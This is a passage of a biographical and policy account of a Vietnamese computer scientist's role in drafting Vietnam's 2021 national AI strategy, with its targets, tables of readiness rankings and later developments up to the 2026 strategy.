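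The second argument has a gap. Most errors make a program work worse, and the overview doesn't explain why these would leave a machine both capable and dangerous. Still, the authors took very advanced AI seriously by the standards of 2018. They wrote that Ray Kurzweil's forecast that human and machine intelligence could merge by 2045 was not quite accurate but well founded. They wanted Vietnam to train AI specialists with good ethics as well as skill, and to include the social sciences and humanities in their courses.

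His later public remarks are shorter and mostly concern teaching. Hanoi University of Industry's *Harnessing AI Technology in Industry and Interdisciplinary Training* (2025) reported that he discussed plans for a conference on AI in industry on 18 February 2025. He attended as chairman of FISU Vietnam, almost two years into his second term, and was also president of its parent body, the Vietnam Informatics Association. He told the meeting that FISU had successfully organised AI4VN, but it can't have done so alone, since the science ministry ran the 2018 event.

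He spoke about responsibility again at a seminar on 19 April, probably also in 2025, when he still chaired the IT Professor Council. The University of Information Technology's *Experts Discuss ICT Workforce Training in the Age of AI* reports his view that AI is changing every part of society, and that ICT training must change direction to support it "effectively and responsibly" and help build a humane society. In 2019 he had worried about whether Vietnam would have enough skilled people, and he was now also concerned with how they would use their skills.

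## Part in Vietnam's 2021 national AI strategy

Vietnam had no national AI strategy in August 2019. Thuy helped draft the one that was in place by the end of January 2021, and then edited a book about it for the Ministry of Science and Technology. The official documents mention him several times but do not attribute any passage of the strategy to him, so the best way to judge his influence is to compare the strategy with what he had asked for and with what other governments were already doing.

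### His call for a master plan

Diễn đàn Khoa học và Công nghệ ended the 2019 interview by asking whether Vietnam needed a strategy of its own. Thuy replied that 26 countries and economic regions already had one, by the count of the consultancies McKinsey and Gartner. He expected a thorough strategy to take time, though, and wanted a "master plan" for AI research, development and application in the meantime. For a definite period, the plan would set out activities and their outputs, a timetable, the allocation of resources and an assessment of impact. It would cover four areas:

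- **Data** that organisations could connect and share. Thuy cited other experts who described Vietnam's data as fragmented and guarded like separate fiefdoms.
- **People** at all three of his levels of staff, with closer ties between specialists at home and abroad.
- **Selected fields** that would receive concentrated investment: defence and security, industry, agriculture, health, tourism and services.
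- **Policy**, including incentives for companies to invest in digital technology and for talented people, especially Vietnamese abroad, to contribute.

The choice of fields was not very selective, since "services" alone covers a large part of any economy. Thuy also did not explain why the ministry's existing AI plan, which ran to 2025, was not enough. Perhaps he wanted a national strategy because one ministry cannot give orders to the others, and much of the data he wanted to open up belonged to them.

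### Who drafted the strategy

Thuy had been advising the government on AI since at least 2018. That year he was first author of a report on AI in Vietnam that 15 experts presented to Deputy Prime Minister Vũ Đức Đam. In 2019 he co-wrote a second report to Đam, from the science ministry. Nguyễn, Nguyễn and colleagues (2021) list both reports in *Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, the book that Thuy edited.

On 26 December 2019 the government office relayed an instruction from Đam, who had twice received Thuy's advice, that the ministry should write a national strategy. Đam signed the result, Decision 127, on 26 January 2021, according to a published record of the Prime Minister's *National Strategy for Research, Development, and Application of Artificial Intelligence until 2030* (2021). Thuy may well have helped to persuade him, but so may the many co-authors.

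An eight-member board and an editorial team of 17 experts drafted the strategy. Bùi Thế Duy, later the director of VNU, headed the board, and Thuy and Lý Hoàng Tùng of the ministry's high-tech department were its deputy heads. Only Thuy and Tùng belonged to both bodies. The English version of the drafters' findings, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Analytical Report Towards a National Strategy of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), calls the board a "Steering Committee", which suggests that its members supervised the work of others. The Vietnamese original, Bộ Khoa học và Công nghệ's *Báo cáo phân tích xây dựng Chiến lược trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2021), calls it a "Ban Soạn thảo", or drafting board. Thuy's place on the editorial team also suggests that he had a hands-on role.

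Some passages of the analytical report closely resemble his own words. It ends by calling AI talent "the core factor to ensure the success of AI development", which is almost the headline of his interview, and it also includes his point about Vietnam's high share of AI papers. He may have supplied both, or they may come from the earlier reports he co-wrote. But the two bodies had 23 members between them, and many other experts shared his view of talent, so the resemblance is not enough to credit him with particular passages.

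### The drafters' diagnosis

The drafters called Vietnam's infrastructure for AI "almost negligible" and found almost no open AI platforms specific to the country. Vietnam spent about 0.4% of GDP on research and development in all subjects. It had no permanent agency to manage AI and no separate legal framework for it. The drafters estimated that about 700 researchers were working in AI-related fields in Vietnam, about 300 of them experts, and that another 900 Vietnamese researchers were abroad.

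Their data confirmed one of Thuy's more hopeful claims. Between 1996 and 2018, 5.3% of Vietnam's Scopus papers were on AI, the highest share among the ten Southeast Asian countries and slightly ahead of Singapore's 5.0%. In the number of AI papers, however, Vietnam now ranked fifth rather than fourth.

Three state programmes had spent only 169 billion dong, about $7.3 million, on 96 AI projects since 2006. KC4.0/19-25, of which Thuy was deputy head, funded just ten of these but supplied 37% of the money. Its AI projects received an average of 6.2 billion dong each, compared with 0.85 billion for those funded by NAFOSTED, the national science fund. The count of ten is lower than the 17 projects Thuy had mentioned in 2019, perhaps because some of the 17 had not yet received their money or because the drafters used a narrower definition of AI.

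The report also gives headcounts that can be compared with Thuy's figure of a tenth of demand. Four large technology companies (FPT, CMC, Viettel and VNPT) had 615 AI staff between them and a current demand for 1,772. They had 35% of the staff they needed if 1,772 was the total, or 26% if it was the number of extra people they wanted. The share falls below a tenth only when measured against their forecast for the next five years, 8,580 people. CMC alone accounted for 1,250 of the current demand, so one company's ambitious plans could change these shares considerably.

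The drafters' legal proposals were a decree on personal data, rules on who is responsible for what AI does, standards for evaluating AI products, and "sandboxes" where companies can test a technology under special rules. They mentioned ethical risks but planned only for specialised AI, such as translation or face recognition, because they thought general AI was not feasible in the near future.

### The targets and his requests

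The main numerical targets appear in the ministry's English translation, *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence Research, Development and Application through 2030* (2021):

| Target | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | Top 5 | Top 4 |
| Rank in the world | Top 60 | Top 50 |
| AI brands well regarded in the region | 5 | 10 |
| National centres for big data and high-performance computing | 1 | 3 |
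| National AI innovation centres | 2 | 3 |
| Key research and training institutions, new or upgraded | 10 | No number |
| Institutions among ASEAN's top 20 for AI | No number | At least 1 |
| Open, connectable data sets | No number | 50 |

The strategy met some of Thuy's requests much better than others:

| His request in 2019 | The 2021 strategy |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Numbers for rankings, brands, centres and data sets, but not for trained staff |
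| Timetable | Two deadlines, 2025 and 2030 |
| Resources | The finance ministry was to arrange funds, with no sum attached to the task |
| Impact assessment | Aims such as shorter waits for public services, with no figures for judging success |
| Shared data | 50 open data sets, and sharing "on the principle of mutual benefit" |
| Trained people | Experts, engineers, short courses for students and career changers, and basic AI skills for workers |
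| Selected fields | Focused investment in defence and security, natural resources, the environment and public services, but tasks for ministries in most other fields too |
| Policy and incentives | Special rules to attract venture capital, and better policies for foreign investors |

The drafters had proposed 500 AI specialists and 5,000 engineers by 2025, rising to 800 and 8,000 by 2030. They also wanted papers and patents to grow by 20% a year, and waiting times and costs for users of online public services to fall by 10%. The strategy's objectives include none of these figures, and the drafters' goal of 20 "world-class" brands became a goal of ten regional ones. Someone evaluating the strategy in 2030 could therefore count data sets but would have no agreed target for the number of engineers. It is not known whether Thuy favoured or opposed the figures.

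The overlap with his four areas is only weak evidence of Thuy's influence. Most national strategies had similar contents, and Vietnam's would probably have covered most of what he wanted even if he had not been on the board. The drafters looked at the plans of 35 countries and found nine common subjects, including data, training, investment and policy. They also cited a World Economic Forum guide that groups a strategy's measures under regulation, research, skills, adoption and international cooperation. Vietnam's strategy covers all five, with research and skills under one heading, and adds a heading for data and computing.

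### The book he edited

The ministry's high-tech department published the book in 2021 with money from Aus4Innovation, an Australian aid programme. Thuy was the general editor. The book's eight chapters explain the strategy in more detail and also serve as a textbook on governing AI. Its intended readers include students at the ministry's academy and at universities of law, economics and social science.

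His seven co-authors each wrote a chapter. Nguyễn Long Giang covered data and computing, Huỳnh Thị Thanh Bình the workforce, Lê Thanh Hà research, Lý Hoàng Tùng companies and the AI community, Trần Quốc Long applications, Nguyễn Thị Quế Anh law and society, and Bùi Thu Lâm the measurement of progress. The first chapter, an overview, has no named author. Thuy probably wrote or at least compiled it, since he is the only one of the eight without a chapter and it repeats parts of his 2019 interview almost word for word. Much of it comes from the analytical report, and some of it was out of date. A few pages after summarising the new strategy, the chapter still describes Vietnam's lack of a national AI policy as a problem.

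The overview recommends that the state act as a strategic investor in the core parts of AI, and regrets that no national body coordinates the work. It advises a latecomer like Vietnam to choose priorities according to its own needs and concentrate its resources on them. It also lists five programmes to support the strategy:

1. training highly skilled AI staff;
2. building three national data and computing centres;
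3. a national AI research programme;
4. support for AI companies;
5. open data sets for particular fields.

This is the closest the published documents come to the master plan Thuy had wanted, because each programme has at least one lead institution. But all five programmes run from 2020 to 2030, with no intermediate steps or budgets.

The co-authors made more specific recommendations. Giang set out a design for a national data and computing centre. Bình dealt with degrees, short certificates and ways to attract resources from Vietnam and abroad. Tùng looked for lessons in Spain, Israel and South Korea. Long wanted technical standards, investment in a few strong products and encouragement for companies to develop AI applications.

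The overview's discussion of risk is mainly about work. It cites a forecast by Oxford Economics and Cisco that technology would make about 1.8 million jobs in Vietnam redundant by 2028, so that many people would need retraining. It also warns that criminals could use AI, and says governments should identify the unwanted effects of AI products and attend to ethics and safety. It omits the threat to human survival that Thuy and his UET colleagues had raised earlier. This may be because the drafters thought general AI was still far off, but Thuy may also have thought the subject out of place in a ministry textbook.

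Quế Anh, not Thuy, wrote the fuller treatment of law. Her chapter begins with the social side of AI, then discusses how law lags behind technology and what status AI should have in legal relations. About 16 pages deal with private law, which governs dealings between people or companies, such as contracts and compensation, and about two deal with public law, which covers the state's own powers. That balance is odd for a book about a strategy to use AI throughout public administration, policing and defence.

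### Results by 2025 and 2026

The strategy's ranking targets are the easiest to check, although its objectives do not specify which ranking to use. Vietnamese officials have generally used the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights. The figures below combine those in Thuy's book with those in *Quản lý nhà nước về phát triển và ứng dụng trí tuệ* (2025), the Ministry of Information and Communications' *Vietnam ranks 5th in ASEAN in Government AI Readiness Index* (2024) and VnExpress' *Vietnam climbs 14 places in AI readiness ranking*.

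| Index | World rank | ASEAN rank | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 70th | 6th | 50.81 |
| 2020 | 76th | 7th | Not available |
| 2021 | 62nd | 6th | 51.82 |
| 2022 | 55th | 6th | 53.96 |
| 2023 | 39th | 5th | 54.48 |

On this measure Vietnam reached the world's top 60 three years early and ASEAN's top five two years early. But in the 2025 index, which used a new method, it scored 59.98 and fell just behind the Philippines, at 60.51, so it was no better than sixth in ASEAN in the target year.

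The ranks also exaggerate the progress, since Vietnam rose 16 places in 2023 by gaining about half a point. Lý Hoàng Tùng told VnExpress that the 2021 rise was due to the publication of the strategy. This is plausible because the index gives credit for having a strategic vision. A government can therefore gain places by publishing a plan, before carrying out any of it. The index measures how ready a government is to use AI in public services, whereas the strategy's target was about research, development and application.

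Vietnam probably missed its computing target. The first centre was due in 2025, but in September that year the science minister, Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng, was still describing a national AI supercomputing centre as something Vietnam planned to build, VietNamNet reported. He also described shared open data sets as planned, but those were not due until 2030.

No national count of the brands, innovation centres or key institutions is available. On 19 November 2025, the ministry asked for reports on the strategy's results, according to Quảng Ngãi's provincial science department (Sở Khoa học và Công nghệ Quảng Ngãi, 2025), which sent one in December. The country's first annual report on AI came out on 31 December 2025. Its survey covered 50 companies, 127 research and teaching institutions and 142 organisations that use AI, according to VNU-ITI's *For the first time, the 2025 Annual Report on Artificial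 Intelligence* (2025). Regular surveys of this kind from 2021 would have made the impact assessment that Thuy wanted much easier.

By then the government had started to fill some of the gaps. A draft revision of May 2025, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Sửa đổi, bổ sung Chiến lược quốc gia về nghiên cứu* (2025), proposed a target of more than 50,000 AI experts and engineers by 2030, over five times the number the drafters had proposed in 2020. It also proposed reserving shares of public funds for AI, including about 5% of the national science fund and 30% of a high-tech venture fund, and requiring yearly reports to the prime minister. These draft provisions came much closer to Thuy's requests for resources and assessment.

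### The 2026 strategy and the AI law

The government approved a new strategy on 28 August 2026. It aims to redesign government, business and public services around AI, rather than only to develop AI and add it to existing work. According to the State Bank of Vietnam (2026), the targets for 2030 are to be among Southeast Asia's top three countries for AI research and development, to use AI in all online public services and to have at least eight Vietnamese-language AI models. The target for 2045 is to be in Asia's top ten. The strategy treats people, infrastructure and data as the foundations, much as Thuy did in 2019, and one of its six groups of measures covers monitoring and evaluation. The AI law, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, gave Vietnam the separate legal framework that the drafters had found missing in 2020. When the minister announced the law in September 2025,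 VietNamNet reported that its planned principles included stricter control where risks are greater, transparency and keeping people at the centre. Thuy has no documented part in either the law or the 2026 strategy.
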